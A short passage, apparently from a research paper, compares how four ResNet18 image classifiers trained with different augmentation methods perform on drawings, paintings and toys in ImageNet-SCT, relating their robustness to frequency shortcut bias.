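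Testing the same four ResNet18s from 2023 on the drawings, paintings and toys in ImageNet-SCT shows how their robustness compares with their use of shortcuts. The average true positive rate on these images was 0.37 for standard training, 0.40 for AugMix, 0.42 for AutoAugment and 0.49 for SIN. The SIN network scored highest even though it was strongly biased towards "siamese cat" on images filtered with the cat map. Training on restyled photographs probably prepared it for paintings and drawings, whether or not it relied on a few frequencies to recognise cats.
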